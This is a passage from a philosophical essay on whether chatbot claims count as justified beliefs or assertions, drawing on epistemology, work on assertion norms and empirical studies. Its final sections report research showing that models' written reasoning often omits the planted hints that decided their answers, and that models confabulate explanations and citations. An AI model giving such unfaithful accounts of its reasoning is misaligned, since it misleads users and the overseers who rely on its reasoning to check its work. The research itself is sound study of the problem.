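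Henry Kyburg drew a paradox from such lotteries in 1961. If a high probability is enough to justify a belief, a person is justified in believing that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for every ticket. If justified beliefs can be combined, the person is also justified in believing that all the tickets will lose, which is certainly false.

Courts face a related puzzle, known as the proof paradox. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organisers sue one spectator, with no evidence except these numbers. The probability that he didn't pay is 0.501, and in a civil case the plaintiff only needs to show that a claim is more likely than not. Still, it seems wrong to find against him, even if 990 spectators had got in free. A single witness who reports seeing him climb the fence could be enough, even if such witnesses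 are mistaken more than 1% of the time.

Martin Smith explains these cases with what he calls normic support. Evidence normically supports a claim if, given that evidence, it would be abnormal for the claim to be false, meaning that its falsehood would need a special explanation. In one of his examples, a computer picks its background colour at random when it starts, with a one in a million chance of red and blue otherwise. Bruce, who doesn't know this, sees that the screen is blue. Someone in another room knows only the odds and concludes that it is blue. If Bruce is wrong, something must have gone wrong, perhaps with his eyes or the lighting, but if the other person is wrong, nothing needs explaining, since the computer was going to pick red sometimes.

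Smith holds that Bruce's belief is justified and the belief based on the odds isn't, even if Bruce's is slightly less likely to be true. The witness at the rodeo is like Bruce, and the attendance figures are like the odds.

Some generated claims differ from a belief that a ticket will lose, even though a network calculates probabilities and a program picks from them to produce every claim. The probability of 0.97 in our example doesn't mean that 97% of countries have Paris as their capital. If Paris were not the capital of France, we would need to explain how thousands of atlases, treaties and news reports got it wrong. If 14 March were not Brekke's birthday, we would need to explain why the obituary gave that date. In both cases the training text normally supports the claim.

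A model's claim that Brekke is Norwegian, when based on her name, is much more like the ticket case. Nobody would be astonished if she turned out to be Danish, because some people with such names are. A model that relied on this pattern a thousand times might be right 950 times, but each claim would still be like the case against the spectator.

There is a strong case that Smith's distinction has no bearing on justification. Every inductive conclusion could be false, and we rely on medical tests, weather forecasts and opinion polls with known error rates. Testimony looks statistical too. We believe obituaries because they are mostly right about birthdays, and if a tenth of them were wrong, for whatever reason, we would stop believing them. On this view, the holder of the ticket is justified in believing that it will lose but doesn't know that it will. The court's reluctance may have more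 to do with fairness, since the spectator would be held responsible for what other people did.

Someone who takes this view has to accept that a conjunction of justified beliefs may not itself be justified. Goldman noticed a similar problem in his own theory, which is that a chain of reliable steps can be unreliable. If each of fourteen successive inferences has a 95% chance of preserving the truth, the conclusion has less than an even chance of being true. He replied that the ordinary notion of justification had developed without anyone considering such cases. Smith avoids the problem but has to say that a belief with odds of a million to one in its favour can be less justified than one with odds of a hundred to one, which is also hard to accept.

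For generated claims, much of the disagreement disappears if the model's wording shows whether it is claiming a probability or a fact. Both sides can agree that the pattern in names justifies "Brekke is probably Norwegian", but they disagree about whether it justifies "Brekke is Norwegian". To defend the unqualified claim, probabilists seem to need a threshold that nobody has been able to set. Smith's test at least identifies what is wrong with that claim, which is that nothing about Brekke in particular supports it.

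### Could the model easily have been wrong?

Some philosophers hold instead that knowledge requires a belief to track the truth. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and Its Rivals*, explains the two main versions of this condition. Robert Nozick's sensitivity condition requires that, in the nearest possible situations where the claim is false, the person would not believe it if they used the same method. Safety requires the claim to be true in all the nearest situations where the person believes it by the same method.

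The belief that a lottery ticket will lose is not sensitive, because a person would still believe it if the ticket were going to win. Arguably it isn't safe either, since only a few balls would have to fall differently for it to be false.

For a fact like a birthday, safety as stated is too easy to satisfy. If a model guesses 14 March and Brekke was born then, the date is also right in every nearby situation where the model guesses it, because her birthday doesn't vary between them. The usual repair is to ask whether the same method could easily have given some *other*, false answer to the question. Here are a frequent fact and a rare one, using the repaired version:

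| Answer | Sensitive? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris", from thousands of pages | Only to changes made before training ended | Yes |
| "14 March", from one obituary | Yes | Perhaps not |
| "14 March", guessed | No | No |

If the capital of France had always been Lyon, the corpus would have reflected that and the model would answer "Lyon". But if the government had moved there last week, a model with fixed weights would still answer "Paris". On one common way of judging closeness, the nearest situations are those that depart from actual history as late as possible, so "Paris" may well fail the sensitivity test. Brekke's birthday, however, can't change after she is born. If she had been born on 15 March, the obituary would presumably have given that date, and a model that relied on the obituary would have given it too.

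A model's claims are more likely to be safe when they concern facts that appear often in its training data. A model that has read thousands of pages about Paris would have learned that it is the capital of France even if its training had gone somewhat differently. A model learns a date from a single obituary less firmly, so it might have given a different date if it had seen the documents in another order or if random sampling had selected another answer.

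The guess fails both conditions, as it should. But neither condition can define justification, because only true beliefs can meet them, as Beddor points out. A belief in the false date, 11 March, would fail both however good the newspapers were. Both conditions also refer to a "method", so anyone applying them has to decide what the method was, which raises the generality problem again.

### Corrections that reached the text, and corrections that can't

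Even if a model with fixed weights can't respond to the government's move, it can still benefit from corrections people made before its training ended. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) builds an account on this difference. Reynolds calls an output answerable to the facts to the extent that a mismatch between them can affect what is produced, accepted or withdrawn. The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" is strongly answerable if it comes from a calibrated instrument with logs and standards that would expose an error. It is only weakly answerable if a model writes it because lab reports tend to contain such numbers.

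A model has *derivative* answerability when its training preserves the effects of past corrections. For example, historians corrected one another about the Battle of Hastings, and the model inherits the result. Learning from human text is not enough. A large body of propaganda also shapes a model, but its writers revised it according to how audiences responded rather than whether it was true. *Live* answerability requires a current way for a new mismatch between claim and fact to affect the output, such as through a search result or a sensor reading. Training cannot provide this, because new mismatches can no longer affect the model through training once it ends.

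Correcting an error takes more than such a path. Reynolds lists five requirements: information about the facts must reach the system, the system must be able to register a mismatch, the check must not simply repeat the original mistake, the mismatch must be specific enough to act on, and the system must act in time. A thermometer with a perfect alarm that everyone ignores meets only the first four. When a user corrects a chatbot, all five may be met, but only until the conversation ends, unless something stores the correction.

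We should therefore expect models that rely on text alone to do well where the text is plentiful and stable, and badly on recent, obscure or local facts. We should also expect them to reproduce the patterns of a subject more reliably than its exact quotations, identifiers and author lists. This fits the invented references, which the singleton rate explains poorly. The form of a citation is a pattern repeated in millions of documents, but the link between a title and its author is a specific fact.

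Reynolds also proposes an experiment with two groups of medical questions, one answerable from published guidelines and the other requiring a current measurement from the patient. Document search should help mainly with the first group and a measuring tool mainly with the second. If search alone helped equally with both, that would count against the account. Reynolds concedes that the same result is predicted by a simpler theory, that models do better when they have more relevant information. The harder test is to describe each system's sources and checks in advance, then predict its performance on new combinations better than the simpler theory does. Nobody has yet done this with real systems, so the predictions are reasonable but mostly untested.

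Answerability helps the reliabilist choose how to describe the process behind an answer, though it isn't offered as a theory of justification. "Answering medical questions" covers tasks that depend on quite different sources. Reynolds would describe the process in terms of which records, tools and checks were active, before looking at the success rate. For a model that relies on training alone, the description would include whether people had corrected the relevant part of the training text against the facts. The capital of France and the obscure birthday then fall under different processes, for a reason that doesn't depend on which answers turned out right.

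### What an internalist would still want

Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he or anyone else is clairvoyant. Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York. The belief is true, but BonJour thinks Norman isn't justified in holding it, because he has no reason to think it's true. A model that outputs "Paris" could be in the same position, however often it is right.

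The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several reliabilist replies. One is that people judge beliefs using mental lists of processes they consider reliable or unreliable, and clairvoyance resembles those they consider unreliable. Recall from text would probably be judged more favorably, since it resembles memory. This explains why people react differently to the two cases, but it doesn't establish whether they are right to do so.

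Internalists' second objection is that the victims of a demon who feeds them false experiences seem as justified as we are, although their perception is unreliable. The parallel for models would be two networks with identical weights, trained on the same text, which was honest in one network's world and entirely fabricated in the other's. A reliabilist would normally say that only the first network's answers are justified. That conclusion seems less strange for a network than for a person, because there is no obvious point of view from which the second network has done well.

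Hila separates reliable transmission from reflective justification and illustrates the difference with a theorem. Someone can accept on authority that there are infinite numbers of different sizes, or can follow the proof. Only someone who follows the proof can see why the theorem is true and could find a mistake in the reasoning. Hila thinks that to be like that person, models would need to represent to themselves how they learned what they did.

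This seems right about facts recalled from training, but it does less to show that "Paris" is unjustified, because most people are in the same position with most of what they believe. The word "reliable" causes the trouble, since Hila calls language models reliable transmitters and also says that they persistently hallucinate. Both claims can be true only if they apply to different answers, so we need to say which answers we mean.

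Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, reject the reliabilist's standard. They compare human and machine judgement at seven stages, from perception to values, and find a fundamental difference at each. They argue that people test claims against evidence and other people's objections, whereas in a language model plausibility takes the place of justification, even when the answers are accurate. They call the resulting condition "Epistemia", in which a user feels they know something although no one has exercised judgement.

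They are right that accuracy alone can't settle whether a claim is justified, as the guessed 14 March shows. But they overstate the case when they say that models have no means of registering uncertainty and must always produce an answer. Models do decline questions, and researchers have changed how often they decline by adjusting signals inside the network. They also write that grounded outputs occur only when the network's probabilities "happen" to match the facts. That is accurate for Brekke's guessed birthday, but not for the capital of France, where the probabilities match the facts because training fitted them to text that people had checked and corrected. Nadkarni and colleagues found that removing such text made models less accurate, which would be unlikely if the match were a coincidence.

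## How does a model's claim differ from a person's assertion?

When a friend tells you that Solveig Brekke was born on 14 March, she presents the date as true. If she is wrong and you send a card on the wrong day, you can fairly complain to her. A chatbot can output the same words, but it is much less clear that anyone has vouched for the date.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* describes asserting as claiming that something is the case. But people can say a sentence without asserting it. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, mention someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. The sentence is true and the speaker may well believe it, but they aren't claiming anything about Chad.

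Some philosophers hold that asserting something differs from merely saying it because the speaker takes on a commitment. In *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, Shapiro (2018) compares two versions of this view. C. S. Peirce thought that asserting something means accepting liability for it, much as a witness does under oath. Robert Brandom describes the commitment as a set of duties within the conversation, such as giving reasons when someone challenges the claim. Shapiro finds Brandom's version easier to defend. It fits people's ordinary expectation that a speaker will explain a claim if asked, won't contradict it a moment later, and will withdraw it if it turns out to have no support.

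### When is it proper to assert something?

Timothy Williamson argues that people should assert only what they know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* describes a wave of interest in this idea and in similar rules for action and belief. The rule would explain why "How do you know?" is a fair reply to almost any assertion, even if the speaker never claimed to know. It would also explain why people hesitate to say flatly that a lottery ticket will lose, since they don't know that it will.

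A weaker rule is to assert only what you believe. Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, rejects the knowledge rule and proposes that a claim must be reasonable for the speaker to believe, whether or not the speaker believes it. In one of Lackey's cases, a schoolteacher named Stella rejects evolution because of her religious faith. She knows that the evidence strongly favors evolution and thinks a teacher should present what the evidence supports, so she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe this and therefore, on the usual view, doesn't know it, but she seems to have done nothing wrong in saying it.

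Here is how the three rules apply to Stella and to some earlier cases:

| Speaker and claim | Knowledge rule | Belief rule | Lackey's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newspaper reader gives Brekke's birthday from her obituary | Proper | Proper | Proper |
| William announces that his coin will land tails, and it does | Improper | Proper | Improper |
| The man with the newly repaired but stopped clock gives the right time | Improper | Proper | Proper |
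| Stella tells her class that humans evolved | Improper | Improper | Proper |

Defenders of the knowledge rule can reply that Stella's job gives her a good reason to break it, just as an emergency can be a good reason to break a promise. That seems possible, though it is odd to say she has broken any rule.

Lackey's rule suits language models best because it doesn't require the speaker to believe the claim. It does require the speaker to make the claim at least partly *because* it is reasonable to believe, a basing requirement that *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) spells out. A model that outputs 14 March because of the obituary comes close to meeting this requirement, but one that guesses 14 March does not, even though the obituary is in its corpus. Even the first model differs from Stella, who knows what the evidence is and has decided to follow it.

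Philosophers disagree about how much support an assertion needs, and even about whether assertion is a distinct kind of act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?*, some think the standard changes with the context, so that a casual remark needs less support than a doctor's diagnosis. John Turri holds that assertion always requires knowledge, while conjecturing requires less and guaranteeing requires more. Herman Cappelen doubts that the word "assertion" refers to a distinct kind of act.

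Williamson compares assertion to games such as chess, which are defined by their rules. Peter Pagin objects that chess players rarely disagree about the rules, and can look them up when they do. The comparison also doesn't explain why a rule of assertion applies to a particular speaker, since nobody ever decided to adopt one. People who deny that language models assert often say that the rules don't apply to models, and that claim would be easier to assess if we knew why the rules apply to people.

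### Something to lose

*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) sets two requirements for a system to be able to assert. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, which means roughly that they serve to describe how things are. The agents it deals with must also be able to sanction it when it gets things wrong.

A base model fails the descriptive requirement. Its outputs have the function of being probable continuations of a text, and a false sentence can be as probable as a true one. If developers use post-training to make the model correct or faithful to its sources, its outputs might acquire the function of being true, because their truth is part of why the developers keep the model. Butlin and Viebahn think such models may meet the descriptive requirement but still can't be sanctioned.

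Williams and Bayne explain that sanction, as Butlin and Viebahn understand it, involves three things:

- people keep track of how credible the speaker is;
- the speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do;
- losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

People keep track of which chatbots are reliable, and post-training adjusts a model's weights according to how people rate its answers. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that anything is bad for current chatbots. They compare these chatbots to a thermometer with a button that users press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. Nobody would say that it makes assertions or that pressing the button punishes it. Losing credibility could probably be bad for a system only if the system were conscious or cared about something.

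The comparison fits post-training well, but it is less clear that an asserter must have something to lose. A dying man with no reputation left to protect can still tell his family where he buried the money. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that his relatives can still think less of him, and that this is bad for him even if he doesn't care. This is plausible, but it requires a view about what is good and bad for people, a subject at least as disputed as assertion.

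Perhaps the company behind the chatbot makes assertions through it. Philip Nickel, who proposed a version of this idea in 2013, describes a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour. The father is responsible for what she says. But Williams and Bayne argue that nobody has the father's role with a general-purpose chatbot. No one at the company chose the words "3 July" or has ever heard of Brekke. The idea works better for a police department that uses a program to issue traffic fines and takes responsibility for each one.

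Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that if we treat chatbots as someone's proxies, nobody is responsible for some of what they say. Löhr thinks the chatbot itself is the best candidate for responsibility, so we must either deny that chatbots really speak or broaden our notion of responsibility. Neither option is attractive, but in practice a person often becomes responsible by repeating the claim, as happened to the lawyers fined over cases a chatbot had invented.

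### Partway to asserting

Unlike Butlin and Viebahn, DeVilling argues that models do assert. If a model without access to anyone's calendar states that a meeting is at 3 PM, it utters a sentence, presents itself as being in a position to know, and leads the user to rely on the statement. This division comes from J. L. Austin, who distinguished saying something, what a person does in saying it, and the effect it has. DeVilling also argues that models trained on people's ratings make such assertions systematically and without any access to a justification.

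This shows that the output has the form and effects of an assertion, but so does a recorded announcement that "the train is on time". To show that the model itself presents anything as true, DeVilling would need to explain what makes the act the model's own.

Williams and Bayne look for a position in between. They think chatbots do something similar to a toddler who, asked what she did today, says "zoo!" She is doing more than making noise, but she isn't quite asserting that she went to the zoo, since she may only half understand the word and has little grasp of what her listener knows. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion, and say it is to assertion roughly what toddling is to walking.

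They give three reasons for taking chatbots this seriously. First, the function of some chatbot outputs is to inform people. Second, chatbots seem to switch between stating, asking, warning and making up stories, which is why a false sentence in a short story doesn't count as a hallucination. Third, chatbots defend, explain and withdraw their claims far better than a thermometer does, though imperfectly.

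Williams and Bayne also argue that the usual objections show only that chatbots partly have the abilities that assertion requires. For instance, critics say that models lack the beliefs an asserter needs. But Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found directions in the internal activity of two Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along these directions made the models treat false statements as true, and vice versa. Williams and Bayne call such states somewhat belief-like. They concede that models' ability to reason about people's minds was fragile in the studies they reviewed, all from 2024 or earlier.

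Mitchell Green and Jan Michel reject the idea that assertion comes in degrees. They hold that a person either asserts something or doesn't, just as a person either promises or doesn't. This seems right for a single act, but Williams and Bayne are mostly talking about the *capacity* to assert, which children plainly acquire gradually.

The term "proto-assertion" is unhelpfully broad because it covers so many different combinations of abilities. It applies both to a toddler, who has interests but can barely explain herself, and to a chatbot, which explains itself fluently but, as far as we know, has no interests. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, complains that disputes about whether models speak fail to separate different dimensions of meaning and agency. To decide whether to trust a chatbot about someone's birthday, we need to know which parts of assertion are missing, not just that it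 is partway to asserting.

### Make-believe and bullshit

Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, denies that a chatbot's outputs are claims about the world. On Ruyant's account, norms of appropriate use determine what a model represents. A map of Lisbon, for example, still represents Lisbon when a tourist misuses it to get around Brussels. A language model represents a class of appropriate texts, and when a chatbot outputs "Brekke was born on 3 July", it helps the user imagine how a certain conversation would go. Ruyant calls such outputs "props in a game of make-believe" and holds that anyone who takes them as information is misusing the model, as the tourist misuses the map.

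Ruyant gives several reasons. Tokens are often fragments of words, and a fragment of the word "planet" doesn't stand for a fragment of a planet. Developers train the models on text rather than on measurements of the world, and call them models of language.

These reasons seem weak. Astronomy books are about planets even though their letters don't stand for parts of planets, and an atlas compiled entirely from other documents is still about the world. If, as the account holds, the makers and settled practice determine appropriate use, it is also hard to see how asking a chatbot for facts can be misuse, since companies sell chatbots for this and people use them for it every day. Ruyant answers that vendors encourage misuse and that many people converse with chatbots only playfully. That may have described some early users, but it doesn't fit someone asking about a tax deadline.

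The philosopher Fintan Mallory reached a similar view in 2023 through a different argument. Williams and Bayne object that his view leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a pocket calculator, except that the chatbot is a better prop for make-believe. Still, the make-believe account is right that a generated paragraph becomes a real statement when a person sends it under their own name. Ruyant compares this to an engineer's model of a bridge, which is a fiction until someone builds the bridge.

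Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that ChatGPT produces bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Lying is different because a liar has to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it. They separate "hard" bullshit, where the speaker also tries to mislead people about what he is doing, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth, and they argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that something has gone wrong only when the output is false, although the same process produces the true outputs.

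Hicks, Humphries and Slater's complaint about "hallucination" is a good one, and it applies to the lucky birthday. But their charge that models are indifferent to truth faces two objections. First, indifference is normally an attitude, so a system without attitudes can't be indifferent in that sense. They could reply that they mean only that nothing in the system is directed at truth. Second, Butlin and Viebahn disagree even with that narrower claim, because they think training for correctness may give outputs the function of being true. Models also decline questions when internal signals mark a name as unfamiliar, and they abstain more when told that errors lose points. A system with no sensitivity to truth would be unlikely to behave this way, though models' sensitivity is patchy.

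The label "bullshit" is also too broad, since it would apply to both "Paris" and "3 July". It seems better to use it only for a guess that a model presents as a fact.

### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

G. E. Moore noticed in the 1940s that it is absurd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe it is raining," even though the sentence could easily be true, since it can rain without the speaker believing it. The usual explanation is that asserting "it is raining" presents the speaker as believing it, and the speaker then denies believing it. The absurdity disappears if a person merely reads the words aloud.

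Zheng and colleagues used Moore's sentences to test whether eleven open models and Claude Haiku 5.5 understand what an assertion requires of a speaker. They took 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and gave each one three endings: "but I don't believe that" (Moore's sentence), "but that's okay", and "but it isn't". The models had to say, with and without written reasoning first, whether it made sense for someone to say each resulting sentence sincerely. Nearly all of them accepted the "okay" sentences most often, Moore's sentences less often, and the contradictions least often, which is also how people rank them.

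The models could have learned simply that this string of words is bad. So the researchers described a classroom where Robin reads the first half from a worksheet and then adds her own comment. The table shows how much more often the models accepted each sentence in the classroom, in percentage points:

| What Robin says | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reads "The side gate is closed", adds "but I don't believe that" | +53 | +40 |
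| Reads it and adds "but that's okay" | +6 | +15 |
| Says "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", reading nothing | −4 | +10 |

The classroom mostly rescued the sentence that Robin was reading, so the models did respond to the difference between reading and asserting.

Zheng and colleagues then asked where these judgments come from. If a hearer reasons about the speaker, then after hearing an utterance $u$, the probability that the speaker is in a state $s$ should be

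$$L(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\, S(u \mid s)$$

where $P(s)$ is how likely the state was beforehand and $S(u \mid s)$ is how likely a speaker in that state is to say $u$. A "state" here covers what is true, what evidence Robin has, what she believes, and whether she is asserting or doing something else. The researchers had each model rate what Robin would say in each of twelve states. Separately, they had it rate which state she was probably in, given what she said.

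In one of these states, Robin has checked that something is true but can't bring herself to believe it. For example, she is on a glass skywalk and has seen the inspection report, but still expects the floor to give way. Almost all the models rated it as possible that she might say the skywalk is *not* safe. These ratings followed her belief over her evidence, so most of the models treated assertion as governed by the belief rule. They would presumably predict that Stella will teach creationism. However, the models were rating what Robin was likely to say, and people mostly say what they believe, so the ratings reveal less about what the models would count as proper to say.

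The two sets of ratings were inconsistent. Most models answered that Robin wouldn't say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that it is" in this state, but when told that she *had* said it, they gave this state as a likely explanation. Only four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting were consistent across all twelve states, and mismatches were more common with reasoning switched on.

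Part of the mismatch may come from the scoring, which treats very low ratings as zero. Suppose Robin would say the sentence 2% of the time on the skywalk and 0.1% of the time in any other state. If the states were equally likely beforehand, a good reasoner who heard the sentence should consider the skywalk 20 times as likely as each other state, even though Robin would almost never say it there.

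The written reasoning supports the researchers' conclusion more directly. They had another language model sort 1,741 pieces of reasoning into steps. When the prompt gave no context, the models rejected the sentence by citing a rule in 70% of the pieces, either naming Moore's paradox or stating that sincere assertion implies belief. None of the pieces worked from Robin's evidence and belief to what she could assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. They caution that written reasoning may not match the computation behind an answer, and that larger models may behave differently.

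The study tests how models judge Robin, so it doesn't directly test whether they follow any rule in their own claims. But it suggests how a model could correctly explain that sincere assertion implies belief and still make up a birthday. If its answer about Brekke also described its probabilities, it would be something like "She was born on 3 July, but I have no idea when she was born." The answer's absurdity is hidden only because the model leaves out the second half.

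### People forget their sources too

Comparing a chatbot with an ideal speaker who remembers where every belief came from would be unfair. Goldman later described a woman called Sally, who read in a serious newspaper's science pages that broccoli is good for you. She still believes it but has forgotten where she learned it. She seems justified, and nobody would scold her for telling a friend. If she had read it in a disreputable tabloid instead and forgotten that, Goldman holds that her belief wouldn't be justified, although she couldn't tell the two situations apart. An internalist is more likely to say she is equally justified in both, perhaps because she seems to remember that broccoli is good for you.

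Goldman's view applies easily to a model that retains a date from an obituary. An internalist who thinks Sally's feeling of remembering justifies her belief would have to find something similar in a model, and a familiarity signal resembles that feeling only loosely at best.

Psychologists have found that people often misjudge where their memories came from. Marcia Johnson and colleagues argued that memories don't include a record of their source, so people infer it from other features, such as how vivid the memory is and whether it includes details of a place. In 1989 Larry Jacoby and colleagues had people read a list of made-up or obscure names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. Straight afterwards, people could tell that these names weren't famous, because they remembered the list. A day later, the names still felt familiar but people no longer knew why, so they were more likely to call them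 famous than obscure names that weren't on the list.

This looks a lot like Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake about Andrej Karpathy's papers. In both cases, familiarity seems to have stood in for knowledge.

People also invent things. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. The shoppers strongly favored the pair on the right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. Some patients with memory disorders sincerely describe an outing yesterday that never took place. Psychologists call this confabulation, and Williams and Bayne consider that a better word than "hallucination" for what chatbots do.

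### What differences remain?

People track the sources of their beliefs much better than models do, though the difference is one of degree. Sally once knew where she had read about broccoli, and an ordinary person can usually say at least whether they saw something, heard it from someone or worked it out. Pretraining gives a model no comparable occasion of reading to remember, so in most cases it never had a record of the source. Developers can train a model to name a source, as DebugLM was trained to name datasets, and a model that searches the web has its sources in front of it. But neither training nor search gives a model the history of a fact it absorbed in pretraining.

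Knowing that one is guessing also comes in degrees. People are often overconfident, and students guess in exams for the same reason that models guess on benchmarks. Models also have signals that partly separate what they know from what they don't. But a healthy adult asked for a stranger's birthday will nearly always say "no idea", even without a penalty for guessing or special instructions. People confabulate mainly about things they expect to know, such as their own motives, whereas a chatbot may confabulate about anything it is asked. Most wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test came without a hedge. Training could probably reduce this difference more than the others, since models often fail to report uncertainty that they already represent.

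A person usually retains a correction longer than a chatbot does. If you tell a friend that she has Brekke's birthday wrong, she will probably remember next week, and she may wonder what else she has wrong about Brekke. But in experiments, people go on using a retracted detail to explain an event even when they remember the retraction. A chatbot usually accepts a correction at once, sometimes too readily, but unless something stores it, the next user gets the old answer. Developers can add a memory or retrain the model, so this difference is also one of degree.

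The apology that often comes with the correction is more doubtful. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that chatbots can offer only rote apologies, because a sincere one requires capacities they lack. When the chatbot apologised for making up the time in Tokyo, the user might have taken this as a promise to be more careful. A person who apologises for inventing an answer has some reason not to invent the next one, but the chatbot's apology did not make it less likely to invent a time for somebody else.

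Accountability is the best candidate for a difference in kind, at least for now. Williams and Bayne consider chatbots partly accountable, since people hold them to standards and some respond to correction, much as children do. But we correct children partly because they will grow into people who answer for what they say. If a newspaper relies on a chatbot and wrongly prints 3 July, the editor can apologise to Brekke, publish a correction and lose readers. The company that runs the chatbot might lose customers, but nobody there vouched for the date, and the model itself has nothing to lose, as far as anyone can tell.

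## Can reasons, sources or checks added later justify a claim?

Suppose a chatbot says that Solveig Brekke was born on 14 March and, when asked how it knows, cites her obituary. The obituary does give that date, but the model had guessed it and mentioned the obituary only afterwards. The obituary is a good reason to believe the date, but the model didn't base its answer on it. A reader who looks up the obituary still has excellent grounds for believing the date.

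We can ask whether an explanation, citation or check that comes with a claim is a good reason for the claim, whether it led the model to make the claim, and whether it gives a reader justification even if it didn't. These questions need different evidence, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Planting a hint

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it describes what led the model to the answer. They can't tell this from the text alone, because an invented reason can look just like a real one. Instead, they introduce something that influences the answer and check whether it appears in the written reasoning.

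In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues biased two early models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, toward particular answers to multiple-choice questions. In one version, the prompt began with worked examples whose right answer was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. Such biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, and the models wrote explanations that supported the biased answers. Asked whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was a plausible sentence, a model normally wrote that Rooney is a footballer and that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football. When the examples favored "implausible", it wrote that the phrase probably came from American football or golf. Turpin and colleagues reviewed 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

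Developers have since trained models specifically to reason at length. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic asked two of these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, the same questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers corrected for switches expected by chance. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and R1's did so 39% of the time.

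So a model's reasoning often leaves out something that decided its answer. But these figures cover only cases where a planted hint had changed the answer, so they don't show that 75% of what Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes is made up. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues planted no hints. They asked pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" and looked for models that systematically said yes to both, or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. They found this in 13% of the pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on.

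A model can also easily use a hint like the professor's remark without mentioning it, since it only has to copy a letter. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made the hints harder, so that a model had to work something out before using them. The models then nearly always wrote out their working. This fits DeepSeek-R1's success at counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK, where it needed to spell the word out. Written reasoning seems more trustworthy when the model couldn't have reached the answer without it, and less so when the model could recall or guess the answer in one step, as with a birthday.

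The hint test can expose a cause missing from the model's explanation, but it can't show that the reasons in the explanation had any effect on the answer. To find that out, researchers would have to change a step in the reasoning and see whether the answer changed.

### Right actions with wrong explanations

Even a perfectly faithful explanation can be wrong. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.5's explanations were correct by giving it two engineering tasks where measurements could prove them wrong. In each round, the model looked at the measurements, proposed a cause for the problem, chose a change, and saw the result.

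In one task, the model had to speed up ten small programs by choosing among twelve instructions to the compiler, the software that translates code for the processor. In the other, it tuned the training of a small image-recognition network by choosing among 24 possible changes to the settings. An explanation counted as correct if the measurement it named changed as the model had predicted.

| Task | Rounds in which the change helped | Rounds in which the explanation was right |
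|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Tuning a network | 60% | 90% |

For one of the programs, the model recommended vectorisation, which makes the processor handle several numbers at once, because it would reduce cache misses, when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the cache-miss rate stayed at about 22.2%, so the speedup had another cause. In the network task, the model correctly worked out that a change of training algorithm had made the training unstable, but with the remedy it chose, the network's error on held-out images rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

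Chacón Sartori concludes that the basing relation is missing in both tasks, because the successes didn't come from correct explanations and the correct explanations didn't lead to successes. The experiment doesn't quite show this. The model may well have chosen vectorisation because its training text associates vectorisation with fewer cache misses. Its explanation would then be faithful but false, and its choice would rest on a bad reason rather than on no reason. Likewise, a doctor who diagnoses an illness correctly but prescribes a drug that fails may still have based the prescription on the diagnosis.

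The percentages in the table are also less certain than they look. A change in a measurement can match the prediction by coincidence, and Chacón Sartori estimates the uncertainty in the explanation scores at 10 to 15 points. In follow-up runs that varied how much of its own history the model could see, the average share of helpful changes was between 20% and 33%, far below 72%.

Still, the cache example shows that a correct result is weak evidence for the explanation that comes with it. It also shows that a claim can be justified without a correct explanation. Repeated timings gave good reason to believe the program ran faster, even though the model was wrong about why.

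### Citations from memory

A citation is more useful to a reader than an explanation because it points to something outside the model. But the source may not exist, may not support the claim, or may support it without having influenced the answer.

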